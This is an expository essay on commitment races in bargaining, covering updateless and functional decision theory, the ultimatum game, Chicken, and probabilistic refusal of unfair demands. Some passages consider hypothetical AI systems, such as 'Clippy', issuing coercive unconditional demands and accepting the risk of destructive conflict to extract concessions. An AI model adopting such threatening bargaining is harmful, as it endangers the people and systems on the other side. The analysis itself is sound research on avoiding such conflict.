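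The responders in fact committed to about half of the 12 euros, and so did the proposers when they could. In late rounds, players in both versions lost almost no money, while players of the ordinary ultimatum game continued to lose significant amounts. So the ability to commit reduced conflict in this experiment, even when both sides had it. However, the players had an obvious even split to commit to, and their commitments could not fail, so the experiment tells us little about the cases that Crawford and the 2008 article describe.

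### When others can misread a commitment

The models so far assume that players see each other's commitments correctly. Kyle Bagwell (1995) argued that even a slight chance of error can remove the advantage of moving first. Consider a leading firm that chooses its output before a second firm does:

| | Follower produces little | Follower produces a moderate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leader produces a lot | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
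| Leader produces a moderate amount | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the follower sees the leader's output, the leader produces a lot, the follower produces little in response, and the leader gets 5. Now suppose one in every hundred of the follower's reports about the leader is wrong. If the follower is certain that the leader will produce a lot, he will dismiss any report of moderate output as an error and still produce little. But then the leader could get 6 instead of 5 by producing a moderate amount, so the follower's certainty would be mistaken. In the only equilibrium without randomising, both produce a moderate amount and the leader gets 4, as if they had chosen simultaneously.

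Van Damme and Hurkens replied in 1997 that this conclusion depends on ignoring mixed equilibria. In one mixed equilibrium of this example, the leader produces a lot 99 percent of the time. A report of moderate output is then equally likely to be true or false, so the follower has a reason to take it seriously, and he responds to about half of these reports by producing a moderate amount himself. This deters the leader from producing a moderate amount more often, and her expected payoff is about 4.99. Another mixed equilibrium gives her only about 4.01, so van Damme and Hurkens needed a further argument for selecting the better one.

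Giovanni Maggi (1999) gave another reason for the follower to pay attention to a report of the leader's move. If the follower doesn't know the leader's costs, an unexpected report may reflect those costs instead of an error. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller (2000) tested a game similar to Bagwell's and found no support among experienced players for his prediction that slight noise destroys the value of commitment. That outcome therefore seems unlikely in practice.

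Noise may still affect who yields in Chicken. Suppose one driver moves first and the other has a small chance of misreading her action. If he expects her to Swerve but sees her go Straight, he will assume he misread her and go Straight himself. Swerving is then her best response, so this is an equilibrium. It would not be an equilibrium if he saw her action perfectly and responded to it. With noise, moving first no longer guarantees that the other driver yields, and a driver who relies on it may crash.

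### Commitments that respond to other commitments

Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, study commitments that nobody can revoke and that can depend on what others commit to. Smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain, can make such commitments. Players commit in turn, and everyone sees the earlier commitments. A game is "Stackelberg resilient" if adding these commitments, in any order, does not change the payoffs of its subgame perfect equilibria. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, every player's plan is a best response from every point in the game, so no plan contains an empty threat.

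In one example, a player who owns a coin can give it to the other player or keep it, and the other player can then trigger nuclear annihilation. Without commitments, the threat of annihilation isn't credible, so the owner keeps the coin. If the other player can first commit to annihilation unless he gets the coin, the owner hands it over. But if the owner has already committed to keeping the coin whatever happens, the threat achieves nothing. In this model the first player to commit can win at the other's expense, but they don't both lose, because they take turns and whoever commits second can always adapt.

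Landis and Schwartzbach also examine two escrow contracts, which hold a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. Only one is resilient. Suppose that under the vulnerable contract a buyer values an item at 15 dollars, the price is 10, and he loses a deposit of 3 if he falsely disputes delivery. The seller can commit to sending the wrong item unless the buyer commits to disputing delivery of the right one. If the buyer complies, he gains 2 dollars instead of the usual 5, which is better than getting nothing. The seller earns the same either way, so this attack assumes she will harm others when it costs her nothing. The resilient contract uses an arbitrator who sometimes makes mistakes. A false dispute might then cost the seller money, so she has no reason to demand one.

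Landis and Schwartzbach prove that checking resilience is computationally intractable in general, although there is an efficient method for two players who can see every earlier move. The designer of a contract may therefore be unable to tell whether commitments would change how people use it.

With three players, the timing of a potential ally's commitment also matters. In another of their examples, a player, here called Ivy, goes left or right. If she goes left, Kim chooses the outcome, and if she goes right, Jack does. The table shows how each player ranks the four outcomes, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

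| Outcome | Ivy | Jack | Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Ivy left, Kim left | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| B: Ivy left, Kim right | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| C: Ivy right, Jack left | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D: Ivy right, Jack right | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Without commitments, the outcome is C. Ivy knows that Kim would choose B and Jack would choose C, so she goes right. If Ivy can commit first and Jack second, she commits to going left unless Jack commits to going right. If he refuses, Ivy goes left and Kim chooses B, which is Jack's worst outcome, so he complies and Ivy gets her favourite, D.

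Kim ranks D last, so she would like to prevent it. If she can commit before Ivy, she can promise to choose A if Ivy makes her threat. Jack prefers A to D, so he would no longer give in, and Ivy would end up with A instead of C. Ivy therefore has no reason to make the threat, and the outcome is C again. If Kim commits last, she cannot prevent D. Once Jack has refused and Ivy is bound to go left, Kim prefers B to A and will choose B. Jack foresees this and gives in to Ivy.

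Landis and Schwartzbach prove a more general result. If a game is not resilient when some number of players can commit, it is still not resilient when one more player can. The additional player may be able to block a threat by committing before it is made, but cannot restore the game's resilience by committing last.

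## Do updateless decision theories avoid the race?

The models in the previous section treat a commitment as a separate step, such as signing a contract or losing control of a car. An updateless agent doesn't need that step, because it keeps to the policy that looked best under its prior and so acts as if it had committed beforehand. Kokotajlo thinks this makes the race worse, because agents will hurry to become updateless. Others think it ends the race, because an agent that can act as if it had already committed has no reason to commit early.

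### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* contains the puzzle usually used to introduce updateless reasoning. Omega, a perfect predictor of people's choices, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. Omega now tells you that the coin landed tails and asks for the $100.

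Nesov ruled out the easy reasons for paying. You hear of the game only after the coin toss, so you couldn't have signed a contract to pay. You also can't earn a reputation for paying, because you will never meet Omega again.

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 4,950 dollars (half of 10,000 minus half of 100), and refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying only loses 100 dollars. According to *Counterfactual mugging*, a reference page on LessWrong, where Nesov posed the puzzle, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing. Paying can't cause the coin to have landed heads, and someone who already knows it landed tails can't treat her payment as evidence of a prize. Yet an agent following either theory would sign a contract to pay if she heard about the game in advance.

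A symmetric version of the puzzle makes it harder to maintain the common intuition that refusing is plainly right because the 100 dollars buys nothing in the actual world. Omega asks for 100 dollars whichever way the coin lands, and pays 10,000 if you would also have paid after the other result. Someone who always pays gains 9,900 dollars for certain, while someone who considers only the actual result refuses each time, gains nothing, and can't claim to have avoided a loss.

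### Choosing a policy from a prior

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai first proposed, turns this into a general rule. A policy *π* assigns an action to everything the agent might observe. Let *P*(*w*) be the prior probability of a possible world *w*, and let *U*(*w*, *π*) be the value of following the policy in that world. The agent chooses the policy with the highest total of

*P*(*w*) × *U*(*w*, *π*), summed over all worlds,

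and then does whatever the policy prescribes for what it actually observes. An ordinary agent first replaces *P*(*w*) with the probability of *w* given what it has observed. After tails, it gives no weight to worlds where the coin landed heads, so the 10,000 dollars drops out of the sum.

An updateless agent still uses information. If it has to press a red button for a red light and a blue button for a blue light, its best policy is to look at the light and press the matching button. It acts differently from an ordinary agent only when the policy that looked best beforehand calls for something other than the best response to the facts.

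Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision function wherever that function is computed, including inside a predictor or a copy of the agent. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) analyses the theory as a combination of updatelessness and an unusual notion of causality, under which a decision can affect other instances of the same function.

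Both ideas apply in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor puts a million dollars in the first box if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the million, will take only that box. Agents who update on what they see take both boxes, because the second always holds a thousand dollars. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, these agents nearly always find the first box empty and average 11,000 dollars. An agent who takes only the first box when it sees the million averages about 990,000 dollars. It doesn't need to have prepared for the problem, because it can work out on the spot what it would have wanted to commit to in advance.

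In other games only one of the two ideas makes a difference. Suppose a driver in Chicken faces an exact copy of herself and neither sees anything before choosing. Functional and evidential decision theory both recommend Swerving. Updatelessness contributes nothing to this result, since she has no observation to ignore. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* points out that the same holds for an agent facing its twin in any game where each player makes a single decision without observing anything.

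### Why an updateless agent might not need to hurry

Best-responders hurry to commit because they yield to any commitment they learn of first, but an updateless agent need not yield. Suppose Ann and Ben are playing the 10-dollar game by post, and Ben's letter demanding 9 dollars arrives before Ann has made her own demand. A best-responder would ask for 1. If Ann is updateless, she asks which policy for answering such letters would have looked best before this one came. If Ben would only demand 9 from people he expected to give in, a policy of not giving in might have been better. Ann can work this out after the letter arrives as well as before, so she gains nothing by settling her policy before she has thought it through.

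Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who works on conflict between AI systems, discusses this claim in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. The claim assumes that the agent can really reason this way when the stakes are high and can convince others that it does. If Ben thinks Ann is a best-responder, he will demand 9 anyway, and her policy will cost them both the money. DiGiovanni thinks these are big assumptions but grants that, if they hold, updatelessness may prevent commitments that are simply careless. In the earlier example of the two farms, one farm might insist on an equal split only because its owner had never heard of another standard of fairness. An updateless owner who later heard of one could ask what she would have wanted to commit to if she had known about both.

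### Two updateless agents in Chicken

DiGiovanni replies that carelessness was never the main problem. An updateless agent protects its bargaining power by not letting its action depend on the other side's demand. If both agents do this, neither responds to the other, so they are playing ordinary Chicken, where both choose at once. Each will go Straight if its prior makes it likely enough that the other will Swerve, and nothing guarantees that their priors will keep them from both going Straight.

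Suppose each driver's prior gives the other a 0.3 chance of going Straight. By the payoffs used throughout, each calculates that:

- Straight is worth 3 × 0.7 = 2.1
- Swerve is worth 2 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.7

Both go Straight and get 0. Neither miscalculated, and each could have spent years on the decision. Each was wrong about the other, but had decided in advance not to let evidence about the other's choice affect its own.

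With these payoffs, a driver goes Straight whenever she thinks the probability that the other will go Straight is below 0.5. The table shows what happens when each driver's estimate of that probability is either 0.3 or 0.7.

| | Other driver's estimate is 0.3 | Other driver's estimate is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Her estimate is 0.3 | Both go Straight: 0, 0 | She goes Straight: 3, 1 |
| Her estimate is 0.7 | He goes Straight: 1, 3 | Both Swerve: 2, 2 |

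Two pessimistic drivers do well, two optimistic drivers crash, and an optimist benefits from meeting a pessimist. Updatelessness specifies how the drivers should act on their priors but not which priors they should have. So it can remove the pressure to decide quickly without reducing the danger of incompatible demands.

### What if the agents reason alike?

The calculation assumes that each driver treats the other's choice as independent of her own. Functional decision theory allows her to treat the choices as linked if both come from the same reasoning. Suppose she thinks there is a probability *r* that the other driver will do whatever she does, and that otherwise he goes Straight with probability 0.3, as before. Then:

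- Straight is worth 2.1(1 − *r*), because they crash if their choices are linked
- Swerve is worth 2*r* + 1.7(1 − *r*)

These are equal when *r* is one sixth. If she thinks a link is more likely than that, she should Swerve, so even a modest belief in shared reasoning would prevent the crash in this game.

But the belief has to be justified, and DiGiovanni doubts that it usually would be. Two agents can follow the same decision theory and still model the situation differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts in their calculations. Competition may also force them to bargain before they are capable enough to have converged on one method. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, adds that functional decision theory doesn't supply the necessary beliefs. An agent has to start with a prior about how its computations relate to those of others, and with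 the wrong prior it can still enter a commitment race.

Language models provide some evidence about how far artificial agents treat their choices as linked. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* analyses more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. The models seemed to favour copies of themselves, but they cooperated just as much with a stranger whose policy was correlated with their own, which is roughly what functional or evidential decision theory would recommend. However, model families differed a good deal, and the same instruction to be rational moved some of them in opposite directions. A model could therefore be badly mistaken if it assumes that a different model shares its reasoning.

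*Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan 2025) studies interactions in which agents influence each other without communicating or having any other causal contact. Commenting on related experiments, Tim Chan warned that a model which cooperates because it expects others to reason as it does may be exploited by models that don't. Chan saw some evidence that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, was vulnerable to this. To cooperate successfully in this way, a model must also be able to predict the other side, and a cooperative disposition doesn't provide that ability.

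Training can also change the disposition itself. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes copies of a model playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, with training that reinforces answers scoring above the group's average. If all the copies choose the same action, each scores the average and nothing is reinforced. If they differ, the defectors score higher than the cooperators, so training favours defection and the reasoning that led to it, even though a group of cooperators would do better. After such training, Kimi K2.6 became more sympathetic to causal decision theory. These experiments concern cooperation in simple games, not binding demands, but they give little reason to expect that AI systems will all come to reason about each other in the same way.

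### The price of responding

A driver could avoid the crash by letting her action depend on what the other driver does. Soto argues that this involves a trade-off, because responding to information lets an agent fit its action to the facts but also lets others exploit the agent by influencing what it does.

In the last example, going Straight regardless was worth 2.1 to a driver who gave the other a 0.3 chance of going Straight. If she instead finds out what he will do and makes the best response, she gets 3 if he Swerves and 1 if he goes Straight. If his chance of going Straight stays at 0.3, this is worth 2.4, a gain of 0.3. But if he can predict that she will respond, he has a reason to go Straight more often. If his chance of going Straight is then *q*, responding is worth 3 − 2*q*, which is less than 2.1 if *q* is above 0.45.

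Another driver might start with an estimate of 0.7. Without information she would Swerve, which is worth 1.3 to her, and responding is better than that as long as *q* is below 0.85. So two drivers who agree about how the other will react, both putting *q* at 0.6 for example, can still reach opposite conclusions about whether to respond. Soto claims more generally that no prior-independent rule can determine which information an agent should act on.

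The trade-off also applies to what an agent can learn just by thinking. Soto imagines that Omega replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit gives each answer a probability of one half, so a policy of paying looks as good as it did with the coin. If she calculates the digit and acts on the answer, she will refuse to pay when it goes against her, and Omega will have predicted this. But knowing more mathematics is useful for many other purposes. In a commitment race, thinking about what the other side wants is like calculating the digit. A driver who does even elementary reasoning about her opponent's incentives may conclude that he will go Straight, and she will then be tempted to Swerve.

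Soto argues that if the agent learns everything first and then decides which facts to use, the same problem arises for that decision. If the decision depends on the facts, others can exploit that dependence. If it doesn't, the agent has fixed its policy in advance, which makes it updateless. An agent that could foresee every situation it would meet could choose separately for each one. For example, it might use the digit of pi on a quiz show and ignore it when dealing with Omega. But real agents don't know what they will meet, or even which facts they might learn.

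It is also unclear which kind of agent would do better in the long run. Soto likens an agent that stakes everything on its prior to a gambler who maximises expected wealth and may go broke while more cautious gamblers keep playing. An agent that always responds avoids the worst conflicts and might outlast the others, but it might also lose most of its resources to agents that exploit it.

### Do updateless agents have to fear information?

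Eliezer Yudkowsky, who invented timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, objected to Soto's picture of an agent that is afraid to learn. He argued that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it reacts to new information in the way its past self would have wanted. Knowing a fact doesn't oblige it to take the action that the fact would otherwise favour. Information could harm it only if another agent punished it for having learned something, and he thought the punisher would lose by doing so.

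This is a fair objection to some of Soto's wording, and Soto accepted it. An updateless driver can watch the other car and still go Straight. But Soto replied that the trade-off remains, because the agent must still decide, from its prior, whether its actions should depend on what it learns. In the example above, the driver who goes Straight regardless sees the other car coming and crashes anyway. Agents with different priors will choose different policies, and Soto knew of no convincing argument that highly intelligent agents would end up with compatible priors.

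Yudkowsky expects such agents to be clever enough to avoid wasteful conflict. Soto doubts that intelligence alone would be enough, since the task may get harder as the agents get smarter. A program that improves at Go will eventually beat any human, but improving doesn't make a copy of itself any easier to beat. Similarly, more intelligent bargainers can find better ways to cooperate and also better ways to cheat. Intelligence would solve the problem only if skill at cooperating grew faster than skill at cheating, which is possible but needs a separate argument.

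The two also differ over what an agent should do when it learns that another has committed to an unfair demand. Yudkowsky would accept just rarely enough to make the demand unprofitable. The next section examines the strengths and weaknesses of this policy.

### Updating on calculations but not on observations

One participant in the discussion of Soto's post proposed a compromise in which an agent is updateless about what it observes but updates as usual on what it calculates. It would pay Omega after a coin toss but refuse if Omega used a digit of pi instead. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking, so it would have no reason to commit before it had thought. It could still cooperate in the more common problems where others predict its behavior.

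Soto questioned whether there is a sharp line between facts we calculate and facts we observe. The proposer didn't see the difficulty for a program that has a defined input channel and does its calculations internally. Another participant suggested a principled basis for the distinction: an agent with unlimited computing power could settle every mathematical question but still wouldn't know how a coin had landed.

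Soto's more serious objection is that other agents might not adopt the same rule. In the earlier game where an artificial agent can simulate its human opponent, an agent that updates on its calculations would still get 1 dollar. The compromise stops this agent from racing by having it accept whatever a less thoughtful opponent has already committed to. Soto would adopt the rule too if he were sure that no other agent would exploit this, but he isn't sure.

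The proposer was willing to accept some losses, and suggested that such an agent could protect itself where necessary by making an explicit commitment or building another agent to act for it. But it would have to do this before it had thought much about its opponents, which brings back the pressure to commit early. The compromise makes most sense where agents that exploit others are rare, or where being exploited does much less harm than a conflict.

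### Revising the prior

Another proposal, from Macé, Clifton and Kollin's *Open-minded updatelessness* (posted July 2023), keeps the agent updateless but lets it revise a prior that omitted some possibilities. Real agents are unaware of some possibilities as well as uncertain about others, and a commitment race might push an early AI system into fixing its policy while it is still unaware of a great deal. When an open-minded agent thinks of a new possibility, it asks what prior it should have had if it had been aware of that possibility from the start, then reconsiders its policy from that prior.

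*Open-minded updatelessness* discusses an agent called Alice who comes to realise that a predictor might be "Crazy". To put numbers on a case of this kind, suppose Alice is facing Omega after tails, and it occurs to her that Omega might pay the 10,000 dollars only to people who would have *refused*. Let *c* be the probability she should have given to this possibility before the toss. Then:

- paying is worth 5,000(1 − *c*) − 50
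- refusing is worth 5,000*c*

She should pay if *c* is below 0.495. Regardless of how plausible the crazy Omega seemed, she would have paid if she had stuck with her original prior and refused if she had simply updated on tails. The open-minded rule lets her correct the oversight without giving up the advantage of being someone who pays.

The proposal also answers a broader complaint that updateless agents don't really learn. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) begins with a counterfactual mugging that repeats on a single coin toss. The coin has landed tails, and Omega comes back every day to ask for another 100 dollars on the same terms. A completely updateless agent pays every day, because its prior still gives heads a probability of one half. LessWrong's short reference page *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the open-minded version as allowing some changes in probabilities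 without fully updating on the evidence.

Open-mindedness can correct an oversight, but not a disagreement between two well-informed priors. In Chicken, it would help a driver who went Straight only because it had never occurred to her that the other driver might be updateless too. Once it does, she might decide that her prior should have given him a 0.8 chance of going Straight. Straight is then worth 0.6 and Swerve 1.2, so she Swerves. But if both drivers had thought of everything relevant and still gave each other a 0.3 chance of going Straight, they would have nothing to revise and would crash as before.

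Open-minded updatelessness also depends on distinguishing new possibilities from evidence. A driver should change her prior when she realises that the other driver *might* have committed, which is a new possibility, but not when she learns that he *has* committed, which is evidence. His commitment may be what makes her think of the possibility, and she then has to work out what she would have believed without it. If she sets the new probability too high because she knows he has committed, she is in effect updating, and others can exploit her again. Soto regards open-minded updatelessness as a way to look for partial commitments that seem safe given what we now know, not as an escape from the trade-off, though he notes that others hope for more from it.

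### Is there a general solution?

Dai, who started this line of theory, is among those least confident that it can solve the problem. He wrote that he had been thinking about commitment races on and off since 2009 without much progress, and that others seemed to have got stuck in roughly the same place. Yudkowsky could say what he would do in a particular game, but Dai didn't know how to turn that into even an informal decision theory. He considered the problem a fundamental challenge to decision theory, and warned against assuming that we already know what agents should do and only need to build AI systems that do it. He thought the best answer might be for everyone to try to win the races as cleverly as they can, perhaps with some trading and cooperation. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural issue he didn't know how to resolve, and said he had only meant to describe properties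 a solution would need.

Kokotajlo, by contrast, suspects that no simple rule like causal, evidential or updateless decision theory does well when many different agents interact over a long time, learn about each other and modify themselves. Many ordinary people might do better than the best simple rule. He therefore suggested considering more complicated procedures. One is to imagine a wise person with few faults, in a secure environment with good tools, who can consult the formal theories whenever they seem useful. Another is to maximise expected utility but refuse any action that the agent recognises as letting itself be exploited. The agent can improve its idea of exploitation as it learns.

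Such an agent would need to recognise exploitation, and a much more capable opponent might find a trick it missed. Kokotajlo thought this tolerable, since an agent that far behind its opponent is in trouble anyway. Dai was less optimistic about procedures modelled on people, who often give in to threats, even empty ones. An AI system that learned to bargain from humans, or deferred to them, might bargain no better than they do. Kokotajlo agreed about systems that defer to humans but thought those that only learn from humans could become better bargainers.

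The agent that refuses exploitation faces the same difficulty that DiGiovanni found with updatelessness. Its refusal discourages opponents who expect it and adjust their demands, but an opponent may have adopted its own rule against backing down. Kokotajlo accepted this, replying that an agent that never gives in to threats can't be exploited by them but can still be badly hurt by someone who has already committed to carrying them out. How often that would happen depends on the other agents. Demanding nearly everything works well when most of them are best-responders, but poorly when enough of them would rather fight than yield.

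## Can refusing unfair offers remove the reward for committing first?

The simplest defence against an agent that demands nearly everything is to refuse every unfair demand, but this can leave both sides with nothing when they disagree about what is fair. Suppose Ann rejects any split of 10 dollars that leaves her less than 5, and Ben sincerely believes his fair share is 5.01. They both get nothing because they disagree by one cent. Yudkowsky's policy is to refuse unfair demands only some of the time.

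If Ben demands 6 dollars, Ann accepts with probability just under 5/6. Ben then expects slightly less than the 5 dollars he would get for certain by asking for 5. Ann's answer depends only on the demand, so it doesn't matter when Ben committed to it or whether he can still back down. Yudkowsky concludes that commitment races occur only between agents that act foolishly when they meet someone who appears committed.

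Ann's policy sometimes requires her to turn down 4 dollars and get nothing, so she is not a best-responder. Kokotajlo agreed that agents who reason like Ann will probably handle such cases well. He worried that AI systems might not do so, since the standard accounts of rationality recommend best responses.

### The acceptance rule

Let *f* be the most that Ann thinks Ben should get, and let *d* be his demand. If *d* is no more than *f*, she accepts. If it is more, and she accepts with probability *p*, Ben expects *d* × *p*. This is less than *f* only if *p* is less than *f*/*d*. With *f* = 5, the limits are:

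| Ben demands | Ann accepts just under | Ben expects just under | Ann expects about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 |
| 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.14 |
| 8 | 63% | 5 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.56 |

*Ultimatum Game*, a reference page that sets out the policy, recommends that Ben's expected payoff fall gently as his demand rises. According to the page, nobody has derived the policy from a formal decision theory.

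The rule extends to games in which resistance leaves the other side with something other than zero. Suppose Ann yields with probability *p*, and the other side gets *y* if she yields and *r* if she resists. Its expected payoff is *py* + (1 − *p*)*r*, which is less than *f* if *p* is less than (*f* − *r*)/(*y* − *r*). In Chicken, the drivers could decide who goes Straight by tossing a coin. The toss has an expected payoff of 2 for each driver, so 2 is a natural choice for *f*. Against a driver who has committed to going Straight, Ann should Swerve with a probability just under 2/3.

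Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, considers a version of Chicken in which each driver loses 100 in a crash and the committed driver gets 5 if the other Swerves. The other driver can then Swerve 97 percent of the time and still make the commitment unprofitable. The more a conflict would hurt the other side, the less often Ann has to resist. But an opponent that would lose little from conflict is difficult to deter, and if *r* is at least as high as *f*, no amount of resistance will deter it. Ann also has to know the other side's payoffs. Samin advises an agent that knows nothing about them never to give in to the threat.

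Refusals must also be final. As Samin points out, if Ann accepts a demand for 9 half the time and Ben can offer an even split whenever she refuses, he averages 7 dollars instead of the 5 he would get by offering an even split first. But sometimes the other side has a good reason to return with a better offer, such as finding that its alternatives are worse than it expected. Ann can't always tell this from a bargaining tactic, so a strict rule against reopening talks will make her miss some good deals.

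In experiments, people refuse low offers more often than the policy requires. According to figures in *Ultimatum Game*, responders accepted 96 percent of even splits, 79 percent of offers of 4 dollars, 45 percent of offers of 3 and 20 percent of offers of 1. A proposer facing them would have averaged 4.80 dollars by asking for 5, 4.74 by asking for 6, and only 1.80 by asking for 9. Asking for more than half would therefore have earned the proposer less on average, although the responders gave up a lot of money by refusing.

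### What disagreement about fairness costs

Suppose Ann and Ben are splitting 10 dollars, and each sincerely believes that their own fair share is 6. Ben demands 6. Ann thinks he should get 4, so she accepts with a probability just under 4/6. On average, Ben gets about 4 dollars, Ann gets about 2.67, and about a third of the money is lost. Ben could have had 4 for certain by demanding only 4, but he thinks that would reward Ann for exaggerating what she is owed.

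More generally, if Ben demands *a* and Ann thinks her own share should be *b*, the fraction they lose is (*a* + *b* − 10)/*a*. Small disagreements therefore cause small losses. If each believes they deserve 5.05, they lose 2 percent. The two farms with different standards of fairness would lose on average a quarter to a third of their water instead of all of it, depending on which made the demand.

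A policy of refusing unfair offers doesn't define which offers are fair. In a 2026 discussion, *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?*, one participant imagined two people dividing apples. Bob says he should get more because he is hungrier, and Alice replies that he should get less because he is heavier. Bob could also double all his payoff numbers without changing how he behaves, so an even split of payoffs has no fixed meaning. The participant concluded that the standard of fairness has to come from outside the game.

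Groups of people seem to differ in how readily they refuse unfair offers. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a textbook chapter, describes ultimatum experiments in which almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30 percent. The chapter concludes that the groups differed in their attitudes to fairness and in their willingness to pay to punish unfair behavior.

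### Opponents who don't adjust

Ann's policy deters Ben only if he considers it when choosing his demand. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni asks why she should expect him to do so. Like two updateless agents, each may refuse to adjust to the other, and Ben may make a large unconditional demand if he expects many agents to comply with it. A reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a post that explains Yudkowsky's policy, imagined Ben answering that he fixed his demand before he knew whom he would face and hopes Ann's dice roll leads her to accept.

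Whether that pays depends on how many people yield. Suppose most responders accept a demand for 7 dollars 70 percent of the time. Against them, the demand earns an average of 4.90, slightly less than the 5 from a fair demand. *Ultimatum Game* calculates that if more than 1 in 14 responders are "doves" who accept it 90 percent of the time, a proposer who can't tell them apart should demand 7. The other responders can restore the deterrent by refusing more often, but not if too many people yield. If a fraction *s* of responders are best-responders, who accept any demand, and everyone else always refuses, a demand for 9 earns an average of 9*s*, which is more than 5 when *s* is above 5/9. So if Ben believes that more than 56 percent of the people he might meet are best-responders, the others can't deter him even by always refusing.

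Refusing unfair offers would also work if all capable agents did it with the same idea of fairness. DiGiovanni doubts that capable agents will all reason alike, partly because the best way to bargain depends on the opponent, so agents that have met different opponents may learn different methods. DiGiovanni still expects very aggressive demands to be uncommon, since more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand. But an AI system with unusual values might think the possible gains from an aggressive demand justify the risk.

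### Punishing the other side's standard

Soto objects that Ben can punish Ann for her standard of fairness, just as she punishes him for his demands. Suppose Ben thinks he deserves 7 dollars, and he examines Ann's policy before making his demand. If she would always let him have 7, he asks for 7 and she gets 3. If she regards 5 as the limit, he demands 9, and her expected payoff falls to about 0.56. If Ann chose whichever policy paid her more against Ben, she would adopt his standard. The punishment costs Ben almost nothing, because Ann's policy gives him just under 5 dollars on average whether he demands 6 or 9. She could make it costly by refusing large demands much more often, but she would then lose more whenever someone made such a demand anyway.

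Ann and Ben are each trying to shape the other's incentives, believing that the other will respond. Each could go on to punish the other's way of punishing. Yudkowsky denied that superintelligent agents would play a game in which whoever reasons at the higher level gets $9. He expects them to bargain in a way that gives neither side a reason to be more sophisticated than the other. If an opponent insisted on such a contest, he would refuse, however sophisticated the opponent was.

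Soto replied that refusing is also bad for the agent that refuses, since it loses the dollar it could have had. He added that the wish not to reward sophistication is an idea of fairness, applied to methods of bargaining instead of sums of money, and other agents may not share it. A new superintelligence that believes most others are simulating it and will adapt to it has a reason to be stubborn. Yudkowsky's reply shows that an agent can consistently refuse to reward the contest, but not that most agents will start with beliefs that lead them to do so.

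The same symmetry makes it hard to say which side is making the threat. *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?* points out that two popular maxims, "reject unfair offers" and "never give in to threats", conflict. Ann's declaration that she may refuse 4 dollars is a threat in Schelling's strict sense, because she would prefer not to carry it out. If Ben never gives in to threats, he should ignore it. One suggested answer was that a consequence counts as a threat only if the wider culture regards it as illegitimate. Another was that threats are departures from some privileged default action. Both answers need a standard that the game doesn't supply.

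### Concessions that don't reward the other side

Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a way for agents with different standards to reach a deal without leaving it to chance. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) starts from the principle that an agent may accept less than its fair share, provided the other side also gets less than the agent thinks fair. Each agent lists the outcomes it would accept, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), with its own payoff first. Each step down this list lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and the other side's by 1, so the other side gains nothing by holding out for a later step. The two agents settle where their lists meet. If the lists never meet, each agent gets what it would have had without an agreement.

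Suppose again that Ann and Ben each claim 6 of the 10 dollars. At each step, each gives up 50 cents and takes 10 cents away from the other:

| Step | Ann's list (Ann, Ben) | Ben's list (Ann, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00, 4.00 | 4.00, 6.00 |
| 1 | 5.50, 3.90 | 3.90, 5.50 |
| 2 | 5.00, 3.80 | 3.80, 5.00 |
| 3 | 4.50, 3.70 | 3.70, 4.50 |
| 4 | 4.00, 3.60 | 3.60, 4.00 |
| 5 | 3.50, 3.50 | 3.50, 3.50 |

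They get 3.50 each and throw away 3 dollars. If Ben had claimed only 5, the lists would have met halfway between two steps and he would have got 3.75, so exaggerating his claim costs him 25 cents.

Stuart Armstrong, another researcher, replied with a less wasteful rule: each agent gets what the other thinks it deserves, which here is 4 dollars each. But Ben's claim then affects only Ann's payoff, so he loses nothing by claiming all 10 dollars. One participant pointed out that an agent with even a slight preference for harming others would do so. Yudkowsky's procedure prevents this by imposing a small loss at each step. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalized the idea in a model where each player specifies the outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. If every player has an acceptable response to whatever the others do, and these responses vary smoothly enough, at least one outcome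 is acceptable to everyone.

The procedure helps only agents that agree to use it, and DiGiovanni describes one that would not. An AI called Friendly, which shares human values, bargains with one called Clippy, which doesn't. Clippy opts out because it is confident that Friendly will back down if they don't use the procedure, and it doesn't consider conflict very bad anyway. It also expects Friendly to demand more if both sides use the procedure, because Friendly would no longer have to fear conflict.

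Suppose Clippy wants 7 of the 10 dollars and thinks Friendly is 90 percent likely to give in. If Friendly doesn't give in, both get nothing. Opting out is then worth an average of $6.30 to Clippy. If Clippy joins instead and Friendly claims $6, lists like those above meet where Clippy gets $3.25 and Friendly gets $2.25. With these figures, Clippy should opt out whenever it thinks Friendly is more than about 46 percent likely to give in.

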